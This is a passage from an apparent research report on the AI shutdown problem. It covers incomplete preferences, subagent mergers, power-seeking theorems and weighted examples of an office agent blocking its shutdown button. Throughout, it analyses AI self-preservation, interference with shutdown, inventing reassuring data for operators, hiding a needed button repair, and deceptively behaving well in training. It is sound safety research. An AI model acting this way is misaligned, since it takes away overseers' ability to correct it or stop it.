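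The members must also agree about which offers are likely. If David expects many offers of pepperoni and John expects few, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between the members might fix this. The committee they designed for the shutdown problem is an extreme case of such disagreement, because its working member is certain that nobody will press the button and its shutdown member is certain that somebody will. Each would gladly give the other full control in the case it considers impossible. Such a contract would leave the working member in charge until someone pressed the button and the shutdown member in charge afterwards, which is roughly what the designers wanted.

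Finally, the argument needs a way to enforce the contract. Wentworth and Lorell say only that they allow arbitrary contracts. But David would do better to break his promise when he has anchovy and is offered pepperoni. People have courts to enforce contracts. Inside a network, a lasting change to the weights could do the same job, so the argument is most convincing for agents that can modify themselves or are still being trained.

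Financial markets give some reason to doubt that a shared gain is enough to make subagents merge. If traders had signed all the contracts that would benefit them, a single utility maximizer could represent the whole market, and most economists deny that one can. Wentworth and Lorell reply that anyone who arranged the missing contracts could charge for the service. That may be true, but if the economists are right, traders have left these gains unclaimed even though they can hire lawyers to write the contracts.

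### Planning ahead without completing preferences

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) argues that an agent can avoid waste while keeping the gaps in its preferences. In his view, John and David do badly because they look only one step ahead and keep what they have whenever they lack a preference. An agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to choose this way.

Suppose the pair has mushroom and knows that it can trade mushroom for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. An agent that compares whole plans rules out keeping the mushroom, because pepperoni is better. It has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, so it may stop at either. Whichever it picks, no available alternative was better, and the agent hasn't had to rank anchovy against pepperoni.

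Petersen's rule for choosing plans, Dynamic Strong Maximality, first eliminates every option that the agent ranks strictly below another. It then eliminates any remaining option that the agent considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. The agent may pick any surviving plan that no other plan strictly beat at an earlier point. This last condition matters when the pair starts with pepperoni and can exchange it for anchovy, and then anchovy for mushroom. Once the pair has anchovy, it doesn't strictly prefer anchovy to mushroom. But keeping the pepperoni would have been strictly better than getting mushroom, so the rule forbids the second exchange.

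Petersen proves that this is enough to protect a broad class of agents with incomplete preferences:

- Their preferences can never force them into a sure loss, even if they don't plan ahead, provided that they have no circular preferences and that everything is certain.
- If they plan ahead with his rule, they never choose a plan that is strictly worse than another available plan. This also holds under uncertainty, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do after it.
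- If they reason backwards from the end of the decision and compare the plans that survive, they don't need that restriction.

So an agent can avoid dominated plans without being a utility maximizer. But it might use up the gaps in its preferences over time, as each choice rules out more of what it can do later. Petersen calls this trammelling. He likens an agent that knows its options to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, even though it had no preference when it set off and would have been equally content to walk the other way.

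The agent might also face choices that it had never imagined. Petersen proves that no trammelling occurs if these choices involve only familiar outcomes. With new outcomes, some trammelling may occur, but it is limited. Suppose we can sort the outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class and none in different classes. Then at least one outcome from each class remains permissible, however many choices the agent faces. This result assumes that the choices involve no chance events. John and David's pizzas don't form such classes, because both can compare anchovy with sausage and sausage with mushroom, but not anchovy with mushroom. Trajectories do form such classes if the agent can compare all those that end at the same time and no others. Each shutdown time then has its own class, and the best trajectory in each class remains permissible.

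### What the agent's behaviour reveals

Wentworth responded in the comments that permissibility was the wrong thing to measure, because the shutdown problem concerns what the agent does. Suppose the agent picks at random between a plan in which the button gets pressed and one in which it doesn't. If it then follows its plan as though it had complete preferences, it may keep acting to ensure the outcome it picked. On this view, the rule moves all the trammelling to the first moment rather than preventing it. Operators need a gap in the agent's revealed preferences, meaning those an observer would infer from its behaviour.

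Petersen replied that we can learn very little from a single choice. Suppose the agent can shut down early with five pages, early with six or late with six, and it picks the last. We might infer it is indifferent between six pages early and six pages late. If so, adding a seventh page to the late option should make it choose late shutdown every time. An agent with a gap might still choose early shutdown, so an observer who assumed its preferences were complete would predict its behaviour wrongly. He also argued that having several permissible plans is useful for shutdown, because the agent then doesn't mind shifting probability from one to another.

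That answers the claim that the gap disappears at the start, but another commenter raised a harder case. An agent has A and can exchange it for B, and then B for A+, a better version of A. It has no preference between B and either version of A. Petersen's rule permits ending with B or A+ but forbids keeping A, so the agent always makes the first exchange. Suppose A is continuing to run with poor prospects, B is being shut down, and A+ is restarting later when fewer people are watching. The agent then arranges its own shutdown whichever ending it picks, so it manipulates the button even though it has kept a gap between B and A+.

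I put less weight on the details of this example than on the general point that avoiding dominated plans can require crossing a gap. Petersen agreed that his rule isn't enough to make an agent respond safely to shutdown, and he had not yet formalized an agent that combines the rule with Thornley's other conditions.

### Thornley's reply from resolute choice

Thornley concedes more to Wentworth and Lorell than Petersen does. He accepts that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid every sequence of bad trades only through resolute choice, which means choosing a plan and sticking to it even when a later step no longer looks attractive by itself. He also accepts that we can then interpret their behaviour as if they had completed their preferences. But he doesn't think this would make them resist shutdown.

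He reasons that completing preferences fills gaps without reversing preferences the agent already has. In the legal summary example, a neutral agent strictly prefers not to write the script, so there is no gap to fill. Trading between early and late shutdowns elsewhere would give it no reason to change that preference.

If Thornley is right, a neutral agent can't become an expected utility maximizer just by filling the gaps in its preferences. Suppose it came to rank a late shutdown with the script, which scores 7, above an early shutdown without it, which scores 3. An expected utility maximizer with this ranking would write the script if that turned an almost certain early shutdown into an almost certain late one. The neutral agent strictly prefers not to write it, so it would have to give up that preference to complete the merger, and the contract between John and David doesn't require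 this.

This protection covers only interference that makes the agent's work worse. One reader of Thornley's argument listed cases where interference might not harm the agent's work, or might even save effort. An agent may have idle moments when interfering wouldn't take time from its work. Inventing reassuring data for its operators can take less effort than gathering real data. If the button needs maintenance, the agent can let it fail by doing nothing. In such cases there may be no strict preference against interference for the merger to preserve.

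### Would contextual values unify?

Contextual values can't negotiate the way John and David do, since one of them may be inactive when another could gain from a deal. But they can still interfere with each other. Suppose the office agent drops its report whenever a chat message arrives and restarts it from the beginning whenever it sees the unfinished file. By evening it has no report, and its operator has had to send the same message five times. A fixed rule about when to stop would have better served both the value of finishing the report and the value of obeying the operator.

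Turner expects many minds made of shards to settle into expected utility maximizers for this reason. His example is an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. If thoughts of dogs keep distracting it from its work, it ends up with fewer diamonds and looks after fewer dogs. Given enough time and ability to modify itself, it would adopt a way of deciding that avoids such losses.

He considers this a mild claim because the agent would choose the utility function based on its present values. It would reject any function whose foreseeable results conflicted with those values, such as filling the universe with tiny objects that barely count as dogs or diamonds. The agent also wouldn't spend much effort working out what to do in situations it never expects to meet. It would become consistent first in the situations it meets most often, which may not include a threat of shutdown.

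The commenter who had put the question to Turner was less reassured, for three reasons. Shards may not be very intelligent, so they might choose a bad utility function by mistake. Competition might push an agent to become more consistent before it is ready. And a utility function that satisfies the agent's shards could still be dangerous for people if those shards differ from human values in content or relative strength. The third objection seems the most important for shutdown, because Turner's argument gives some protection to the office agent's motivations to finish its work and to obey, but protects the operator only as far as the agent cares about obedience.

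### When a simpler value replaces several others

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the work on pooling, complained that shard theorists are so eager to reject the idea of a rational utility maximizer that they neglect how rational agents emerge from shards. Turner replied that he had written about this, but he agreed with another critic that a substantial gap remains between simple shards and shards that negotiate.

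Ngo's own answer is *value systematization*, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. The new value resolves conflicts between the old ones but overrides some of them. Ngo describes this as a balance between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means preserving existing values and goals.

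Ngo thinks neural networks face pressure both to simplify their values and to keep the ones they have. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency because it helps networks generalize. But training also changes a network in small steps, which favours keeping its existing values. He expects early human-level systems to be more conservative about their values than people are, because artificial networks have more capacity and more data than a brain and so less need to simplify.

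The outcome depends on which values the agent combines. In Ngo's examples, curiosity and a liking for new tools might become a desire for power over the world, while obedience and human morality might become a desire to do what people would have wanted in some idealized setting. Even the second desire could change how the office agent responds to a stop message. An agent that values obedience stops when its operator tells it to, but one that values what its operator would have wanted on reflection might carry on if it believes the operator has misunderstood the situation.

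Systematization can replace the subagents' original values, whereas a contract makes John and David both better off by their original tastes. An obedience component with a veto would have reason to reject the new value, but in Ngo's process, training could make the change directly, without the component's agreement.

A mind may not simplify its values. One of Ngo's readers asked why an agent shouldn't follow whichever value feels stronger at the moment, as people often do. Another pointed out that chess players start with simple principles and learn more exceptions to them as they improve, so experience might make values more dependent on context. Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. If an AI that wants resources is trained further with money as the only resource, it may end up wanting only money.

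### What the pooling theorems add

As described earlier, Lee and colleagues found that linear pooling never benefits every component, and that logarithmic pooling can do so only with three or more outcomes. The reason lies in a formula for what component i gains, in average log score, by joining a pool P:

gain = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

H measures how uncertain a distribution is, and KL measures how far the pool's probabilities are from the component's. KL is never negative, so a component gains only if the pool's H is lower than the component's by more than KL.

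This explains why linear pooling can't benefit every component. An average of several distributions is at least as uncertain as they are on average. If the components differ, their weighted average gain is therefore negative, so at least one of them loses.

For logarithmic pooling with two outcomes, let xᵢ be the probability that component i gives to a press of the shutdown button, and x the probability in the pool. The formula becomes

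gain = (x − xᵢ) × ln(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

The pool's probability always lies between those of two differing components. If both consider a press unlikely, or both consider it likely, one gains and the other loses. If they fall on opposite sides of 50%, both lose. Here are two examples with equal weights:

| Finishing's probability of a press | Obedience's probability of a press | Pool | Finishing's gain | Obedience's gain |
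|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 29% | −0.42 | −0.13 |
| 10% | 30% | 18% | −0.17 | +0.10 |

In the second example, the obedience component's score rises even though a button press has become less likely. The definition treats whatever a component considers more likely as what it prefers. This component gave a 70% probability to the button staying unpressed, so its score rises when the pool gives that outcome a higher probability.

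With three or more outcomes, all the components can gain because the pool can become more certain of something that they all rate highly. But Lee and colleagues also construct sets of components that can't all gain, whatever the weights. A gain for one component also doesn't guarantee a gain for the smaller parts that make it up.

If a shutdown button being pressed or unpressed are the only outcomes, and welfare is the log score, then no logarithmic pool of two subagents that disagree about the button makes one better off without making the other worse off. This theorem does not imply that such subagents will never merge just because the button has only two positions.

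Lee and colleagues prove that every component can gain from pooling, even with two outcomes, if welfare can be defined as something other than the logarithm of probability. For example, suppose one component gives a 90% probability to the button being pressed but wants it to stay unpressed, while another gives a press 10% but wants it to happen. Pooling them equally gives 50%, so the probability of the outcome each component wants rises from 10% to 50%.

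The number of outcomes also depends on how we describe them. If we distinguish a press before the agent saves its draft from a press afterward, there are three outcomes, and the theorem no longer rules out a shared gain. Lee and colleagues also compare the pool with each component acting alone, whereas Wentworth and Lorell compare a contract with a committee whose members already have vetoes. The same merger could therefore look bad by the first comparison and good by the second. Training might also combine components even if none of them gains.

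### Shutdown after a merger

If subagents merge into an agent with complete and transitive preferences that don't depend on the menu, the Second Theorem applies again, and the merged agent will often have a reason to hasten or delay shutdown. If it also meets the conditions of the First Theorem, it will act on that reason by trying to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button. Thornley turned to incomplete preferences to avoid this result, and a full merger would make them complete. Agents like those that Thornley and colleagues trained to satisfy POST would therefore have to keep the gaps in their preferences as they became more capable.

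The theorems don't determine whether the merged agent will prefer to stop or finish. With weights of 0.4 for finishing and 0.6 for obedience, the office agent gives stopping immediately a score of 6 and finishing a score of 4. Swapping the weights swaps the scores. Both agents are utility maximizers made from the same two components, but only the first would rather stop than finish after its operator's message.

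The merged goal might also include a stronger form of deference, in which the agent cares about having respected a shutdown request, as Thorstad suggests. The First Theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, even though its preferences are complete.

How the subagents merge affects how much deference survives. An obedience subagent with a veto wouldn't accept a contract it expected to leave it worse off. But it might agree to ignore one stop message in exchange for faster compliance with several others, just as David accepts pepperoni in exchange for less mushroom. That would be a good deal by its own scoring, even if the operator needed the agent to stop on that one occasion.

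## Do the power-seeking theorems need a single goal?

The shutdown theorems don't establish whether a merged agent will prefer to stop or to finish. The power-seeking theorems address this question by counting how many ways of assigning value to outcomes favour staying on. The original theorem covers agents that maximize one reward function. A later version covers many other agents, and whether it covers an agent with several components depends on what we count.

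### Counting by swapping

In the Pac-Man example, there are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, a cherry and an apple, and four of them make a fruit the best outcome. The particular numbers don't matter. If an assignment makes death best, swapping the values of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping the values of death and the apple makes the apple best. Each assignment that makes death best therefore yields two in which Pac-Man does best by surviving, and these pairs never overlap.

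The six assignments form an *orbit*, the set of all versions of a parameter that we can get by permuting its entries. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour staying alive, they mean that in the environments their theorem covers, at least as many members of every orbit favour survival as oppose it.

These environments have finitely many states, and the agent always knows which state it is in. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. When an agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, that average depends only on where the agent ends up, and shutdown is one place to end up. Pac-Man can let the ghost catch him, which ends the game on one particular screen, or escape, which keeps thousands of other endings possible. For most reward functions, one of those other endings is best.

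Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down is stuck with one of these numbers, which is 0.5 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states gets the higher of two numbers, which is 0.67 on average. With nine states to choose from, the average is 0.9.

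Each reward function in the 2021 theorem gives every state a fixed value. The theorem therefore needs a single goal, although that goal can combine many concerns.

### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli replaced the optimal agent with any procedure that takes a parameter and gives each outcome a probability. The parameter can be a utility function, but it can also be something as simple as a number from 1 to 6. Let A be one set of outcomes, such as death, and B another, such as the two fruits. The procedure is retargetable from A to B in n ways if, for every parameter that makes A more likely than B, there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

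1. Each permutation makes B more likely than A.
2. Each permuted parameter is still one of the parameters under consideration.
3. Different permutations never lead to the same parameter, even from different starting points.

Let N_A be the number of parameters in an orbit that make A more likely than B, and N_B the number that make B more likely than A. The theorem is that

N_B ≥ n × N_A

The proof uses the same counting argument as before. Each parameter that favours A has n different partners that favour B, and no two parameters share a partner. With two fruits, n is 2. If going right gave Pac-Man 500 times as many endings as going left, at least 500 times as many reward functions would favour going right.

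None of the three conditions requires the procedure to maximize anything. The table shows, for each of six procedures, how many of the six ways of assigning 10, 5 and 0 in the Pac-Man example make survival more likely and how many make death more likely.

| Procedure | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the outcome with the highest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
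| Pick the outcome with the lowest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Favour higher values, using softmax | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pick death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Even an agent that tries to do as badly as possible usually stays alive, because death is the worst outcome in only two of the six assignments. The random chooser ignores the values and survives two thirds of the time, since two of the three outcomes involve survival. The procedure that always picks death, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", also ignores the values, but no swap can make it choose a fruit, so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply.

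Neither the random chooser nor the stubborn one has a goal in any useful sense. They differ because the stubborn one has a built-in bias towards one outcome. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for every procedure that chooses based only on the expected utilities of the available options, as long as the larger set of options contains n copies of the smaller one.

Choosing an outcome at random is also different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man who picks a random ending has to survive long enough to reach it, whereas one who moves at random soon runs into a ghost.

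The same distinction matters for contextual values that are little more than habits. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that four are fatal and only climbing down a ladder is safe. If an agent takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, most ways of assigning those rewards will kill it. If it instead chooses by where its actions lead, most reward functions will send it down the ladder. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a habit of typing to keep the office agent switched on.

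### An example with two components

To apply the theorem to an agent with several components, we have to decide what the parameter is. It could be the components' utilities. The following illustration does not come from the literature.

Suppose the office agent can shut down, write its report or answer email. It has two components, and each strictly ranks the three outcomes in one of six possible ways, so there are 36 pairs of rankings. For the weighted sum, let each component's best outcome be worth 10, its second-best 5 and its worst 0, and let the weights be 0.4 and 0.6.

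| How the agent chooses | Pairs that end in shutdown | Pairs that keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| One component decides alone | 12 | 24 |
| Weighted sum | 12 | 24 |
| Committee, with shutdown as the default | 22 | 14 |
| Committee, with the report as the default | 6 to 8 | 28 to 30 |

Four of the six possible rankings put email or the report above shutdown, which is equivalent to 24 of the 36 pairs of rankings. The weighted sum has the same tendency, and the two-component agent is as retargetable as Pac-Man. If the agent favours shutdown, swapping shutdown with email in both components' rankings makes it favour email, and swapping shutdown with the report makes it favour the report.

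A committee whose default is shutdown starts running only if both members rank the same alternative above shutdown. This happens in 14 of the 36 pairs, so the committee usually stays off. How often it does depends on how similar its members are:

- If they have the same favourite outcome, the committee leaves shutdown in 8 of 12 pairs, the same two thirds as with a single ranking.
- If they have different favourites, it leaves shutdown in 6 of 24 pairs.
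- If one member's ranking is the reverse of the other's, it never leaves shutdown, because any move that one member wants makes the other worse off.

The theorem's conditions fail when the two rankings are opposite. Swapping any two outcomes in both rankings leaves the rankings opposite, so the committee still stays off. The default has the same effect here as the stubborn chooser's built-in bias.

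However, this protection shrinks as the number of outcomes grows. If there are N outcomes including shutdown and the two rankings are random and independent, the committee stays off with probability

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / N

The chance that two members with unrelated tastes find no outcome they both prefer to being off is 61% with three outcomes, 29% with ten and 5% with a hundred, so with enough outcomes they will almost always find one. Members with opposite rankings never will, however many outcomes there are.

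Contracts between the members also weaken the protection. Suppose the middle outcome is worth 4 instead of 5. One member ranks the report first and email last, the other does the reverse, and both put shutdown in the middle. A coin toss between the report and email is worth 5 to each member, so both would agree to leave shutdown. Allowing such agreements raises the number of pairs that leave shutdown from 14 to 16. Merging the members completely into a weighted sum would raise it to 24.

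Making the report the default reverses the result. The committee now keeps running in at least 28 of the 36 pairs, compared with 24 for a single ranking. (In two pairs, both members prefer either alternative to the report but disagree about which is better, so the unanimity rule doesn't settle whether the agent shuts down.) When the members have opposite rankings, the committee never shuts down. An agent that somebody wants to switch off is usually already running, so this default is often the more relevant one. But a committee that keeps running because a member vetoes shutdown may not agree to interfere with the shutdown button.

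Contextual values preserve the original tendency if only one component is active when the agent chooses. The other component's ranking makes no difference, and the active one puts something above shutdown in four of its six possible rankings. The count is the same if the agent follows one component with probability 88% and the other with probability 12%. But the options themselves may determine which component is active. If the prospect of shutdown always activates the obedience component, only changes to that component's ranking can alter the choice, regardless of what the finishing component values.

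### Changing the reward instead

The other candidate for the parameter is the reward function that engineers use in training. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. On this reading, the argument depends on whether swapping the rewards for two outcomes would lead training to produce a policy that brings about a different outcome. This can be true whether the network contains one goal, ten contextual values or a committee.

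A training process has to be good enough to be retargeted. The DQN algorithm explores the video game Montezuma's Revenge so poorly that it never trains a policy that leaves the first room. Rewards for anything outside that room can't affect what the network learns, so the process can't be retargeted from staying to leaving.

Now suppose a better algorithm can also explore three more rooms. The first room contains a key, one of the new rooms contains a sword, and the agent gets a different positive reward for each kind of item it holds at the end. If training produces a policy that stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, or the agent would have gone to get the sword. Swapping the two rewards makes the agent leave to get it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently good ones will produce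 policies that seek power in the real world for most reward functions.

This version of the theorem doesn't require the network to have a single goal, so it is the best way to extend the power-seeking results to systems with several motivations. But to apply it, we have to answer a question about training instead of one about the network. Suppose a company rewards the office agent for finishing reports and for stopping when its operator says so. We have to know what the same training would produce if the rewards for shutting down and carrying on were swapped. The swapped reward function also has to be a realistic alternative, because the second condition excludes parameters that aren't under consideration. It may not be realistic, since engineers choose rewards for a purpose and few would reward an agent for carrying on when told to stop.

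The tendency can disappear if we consider a different set of utility functions. Turner has pointed out that if a utility function can depend on the agent's own actions as well as its observations, then in a deterministic environment as many functions favour dying as favour surviving. Some function of this kind can be found to fit any policy. If we ascribe a utility function to a network only in that trivial sense, the count gives us no reason to expect the network to avoid shutdown.

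### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the theorem to the goal an agent learns in training. They model this goal as a reward function and assume it is drawn at random from all those that make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

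Suppose the agent then enters a new situation from which it can't get back to any state it saw in training. The rewards its goal assigns to the new states had no effect on its training, so permuting them gives another goal that fits the training data equally well. One available action leads to shutdown, which yields its reward only once, but the agent can revisit some of the other states repeatedly.

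Let V be the number of visits the agent can expect to make to such a state, with later visits counting for less. If V is more than 1 and shutdown is optimal, shutdown must have a higher reward than that state. If we swap the two rewards, the agent can collect the higher one repeatedly by staying on, so shutdown is no longer optimal. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training data lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for nine states.

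The number of states that qualify depends on the agent's patience. Suppose the agent can reach a state after k steps and then stay there forever. V is more than 1 for k up to 22 if each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, and for k up to 459 if each step reduces it by 1%.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the goal is random, the agent is patient, and no reward is negative. The last assumption matters because an agent that expected only losses might prefer shutdown, which would avoid them.

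The theorem requires a single reward function to govern everything the agent does from the new situation onwards, but not what it did before. Only the rewards in the new states affect what the agent does in the new situation, and these can be unrelated to whatever guided it in training. The theorem would therefore still apply to an agent with one contextual value for familiar situations and a completely different one for new situations. An agent whose values kept changing in the new situation would not meet the assumptions.

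Turner objected that trained networks are unlikely to learn such goals. His example was a network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. One goal that fits this training rewards the agent for standing in the bottom left square of any new maze. In fact, the network tended towards the top right and looked for cheese there. A random draw from the goals that fit would almost never produce that behaviour, because most of them have nothing to do with cheese or the top right corner. Turner had predicted that behaviour from the idea that a policy develops motivations related to whatever accompanied its rewards.

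Krakovna answered that the theorem is meant to predict that a network will avoid shutdown, which many different goals would lead it to do, rather than which goal it will learn. She also thought that the motivations Turner described could count as goals that fit the training data, if such goals were defined more broadly, and that power would probably be useful for most contextual goals. But she couldn't make this precise without knowing what a shard is mathematically. It might be a policy, for example, or a utility function restricted to one context.

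Another participant replied that the network only has to act as if it were maximizing a reward function. Turner answered that one can nearly always find such a function after the fact, so the assumption has to predict new behaviour.

Turner still expects agents with shard-like values to seek power, but he denies that this theorem shows it. He seems right about the figure of n/(n + 1), which is a probability only if goals are drawn at random. If training favours goals connected to what it rewarded, the true probability could be higher or lower. Krakovna's more general point still holds, because we might predict that an agent will avoid shutdown without knowing exactly what it wants. But that prediction would need an argument about the motivations that training tends to produce.

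Turner also changed his mind about his earlier work. In a note on one of his posts about the theorems, he calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. He now compares a reward to a learning rate for a single piece of data, because it controls how strongly training reinforces what the network just did. In the exchange with Krakovna, he wrote that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes imagined retracting one or both papers. His complaint is about what people infer from the theorems and doesn't affect the proofs. It also doesn't affect the version in which the reward function is an input to training, because that version doesn't assume that the network adopts reward as its goal.

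### Goals that conflict with power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help achieve many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. As with self-preservation, an agent might decline power because of its other goals. To conclude that AI will cause a catastrophe, we would need the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

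A defender of the theorems can reply that they already count agents like this. If Thorstad trades his goals off at fixed rates, they make up one utility function, which gives robbing a bank a low value. That function belongs to an orbit like any other, and the theorem is about the whole orbit. The theorem therefore still applies to him despite his several goals, but he may be in the minority it allows for. This reply defends the mathematics but doesn't establish whether trained agents will be in the majority or the minority.

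The amount of power on offer may also matter. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concedes that in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by power, so the usefulness of power doesn't help to predict what the agent will do. It argues that predictions are more likely to succeed when agents have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

This might weaken Thorstad's comparison, because a bank robber gets money at the expense of other things he cares about, while an agent with nearly absolute power could advance most of its goals at once. The reply is good when the goals are about results, since an agent that wants everyone to be well fed might seize power in order to feed them. But it is poor for goals about conduct, because an agent that objects to seizing power has the same objection however much it could achieve afterwards.

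Thorstad's objection is strongest for agents that don't trade off all their goals against one another. If an agent maximizes a weighted sum of its goals, a large enough gain in other goals outweighs any finite concern for fairness. If its components decide as a committee, a fairness component could veto seizing power regardless of the gain, as long as not seizing it was the default.

### Permuted goals and actual agents

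Thorstad also argues that we learn little about how a given agent will behave by permuting its goals. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an agent's preference for shutdown over harming people needn't be a matter of luck, even if most permutations of its values would remove it.

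Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2021, noting that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. They added that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This suggests a more modest use for the count, as a measure of how selective training has to be. If only one in a thousand members of an orbit favours shutdown, designers can't expect to find one by chance. But Thorstad can reply that training doesn't select at random, and that a capable agent can learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity even if its training data is far from perfect.

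His evidence for this is that language models understand instructions well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the question, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do. Some newer models bypassed shutdown in Schlatter's experiment.

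The best reply to Thorstad is the argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that training can itself reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. Suppose a policy has a harmful goal and predicts that its supervisors will penalize it for misbehaving. It then behaves well during training, and the high reward it earns strengthens the harmful goal that led it to behave well. Once it notices that training is over, it seeks power more directly. Unlike the count of permutations, this argument gives a reason to expect particular goals. But it also needs two assumptions that the count doesn't, namely that the policy has already acquired a harmful goal and that it can recognize when it is under supervision.

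Thorstad objects that the counting argument would also show that agents favour harmless states. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that agents can move around in freely but never leave, and where they only do something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. So either designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would treat all its states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will choose.

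The natural answer is to count only differences that an agent might care about. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this in Montezuma's Revenge, where they let rewards depend on four kinds of items instead of every possible screen. Counting one more sheep adds no new kind of item, so Dreamland would be no more attractive than an ordinary shutdown. An agent that stays on could still reach many outcomes that differ in ways it might care about.

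With this answer the count still works, but we first have to know which differences matter to the agent. In a network with several components, those differences may vary by component. The finishing component might distinguish a thousand versions of the report, all of which require the agent to stay on, while the obedience component distinguishes only between doing what the operator asked and not doing it. For obedience, there are only two outcomes to permute, and if the operator has asked the agent to shut down, only one of them involves staying on.

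## When is one component enough to make the whole system resist shutdown?

If the office agent's finishing component favours staying on and its obedience component favours shutting down, the agent's response to a stop message depends on which component controls its choice. It does not follow that the shutdown theorems apply to a system with several components only when one dominates the others.

A system can resist shutdown without a dominant component. In the committee whose members cared about reports and email, neither member dominated, but both wanted to block the button, and the committee could meet all six conditions of the First Theorem. Dominance matters when the components disagree about the button. A component might then prevail because it has the most weight, is the only one active at that moment, keeps control throughout a long task, or shapes what the agent later becomes. A component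 can have one of these advantages without the others. For example, it might have little influence on average but complete control for a few seconds.

### Weight and stakes

The following example and its numbers were invented for this report as an illustration. The office agent expects its shutdown button to be pressed with probability 0.1 if it chooses Prevent, 0.5 if it chooses Leave and 0.9 if it chooses Cause. Its task component values an unpressed button at 10 and a pressed one at 0. Its deference component values both outcomes equally, but assigns −10 to any attempt by the agent to manipulate the button.

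| Action | Task component | Deference component |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 9 | −10 |
| Leave | 5 | 0 |
| Cause | 1 | −10 |

Suppose the agent multiplies the task score by w and the deference score by 1 − w, then adds them. Prevent then scores 9w − 10(1 − w) and Leave scores 5w, so the agent chooses Prevent if w is more than 5/7, or about 71%.

This threshold depends on the value of the task. If an unpressed button is worth V to the task component, the agent chooses Prevent when

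w > 10 / (10 + 0.4V)

| Value of an unpressed button | Task weight needed for Prevent |
|---|---|
| 10 | more than 5/7 (71%) |
| 100 | more than 1/5 (20%) |
| 1,000 | more than 1/41 (2.4%) |

An agent with a task weight of 30% leaves the shutdown button alone while it writes a routine report. With the same weights, it tries to block the button when the report is worth ten times as much. An operator who tested the agent only on routine reports would conclude that deference dominates.

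The threshold falls because the deference component's objection is fixed, like the trained dislike of manipulation discussed earlier. If the objection grew in proportion to the task's value, the threshold would stay at 5/7. So when researchers find that an agent leaves its shutdown button alone, they should also check whether its reluctance to interfere with it grows with the task's value.

The deference component violates the First Theorem's condition of Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because it penalizes the interference itself. In a weighted sum, the whole agent violates the condition if deference has any weight. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent with a task weight of 0.9. But that agent still blocks the button, because deference has too little weight to stop Prevent from outscoring Leave, 7.1 to 4.5.

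A component may need almost no weight to make the system resist shutdown if the other components don't penalize resistance. Suppose the shutdown button needs repair, and the deference component doesn't count failing to report this as manipulation. The deference component then assigns 0 to keeping quiet, so any positive weight on the task component is enough to make the system withhold the report.

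*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a similar case in which an AI mostly wants to do well by its training criteria but also gives a small weight to gaining power in the long term. If its developers offer it a large immediate reward for misbehaving, the long-term component is probably too weak to make it refuse. But the AI might quietly undermine the developers' control of future models if it is unlikely to be caught soon. Its other motivations may be too short-term for being caught much later to matter, so the long-term component doesn't have to outweigh them.

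### Control at the moment of choice

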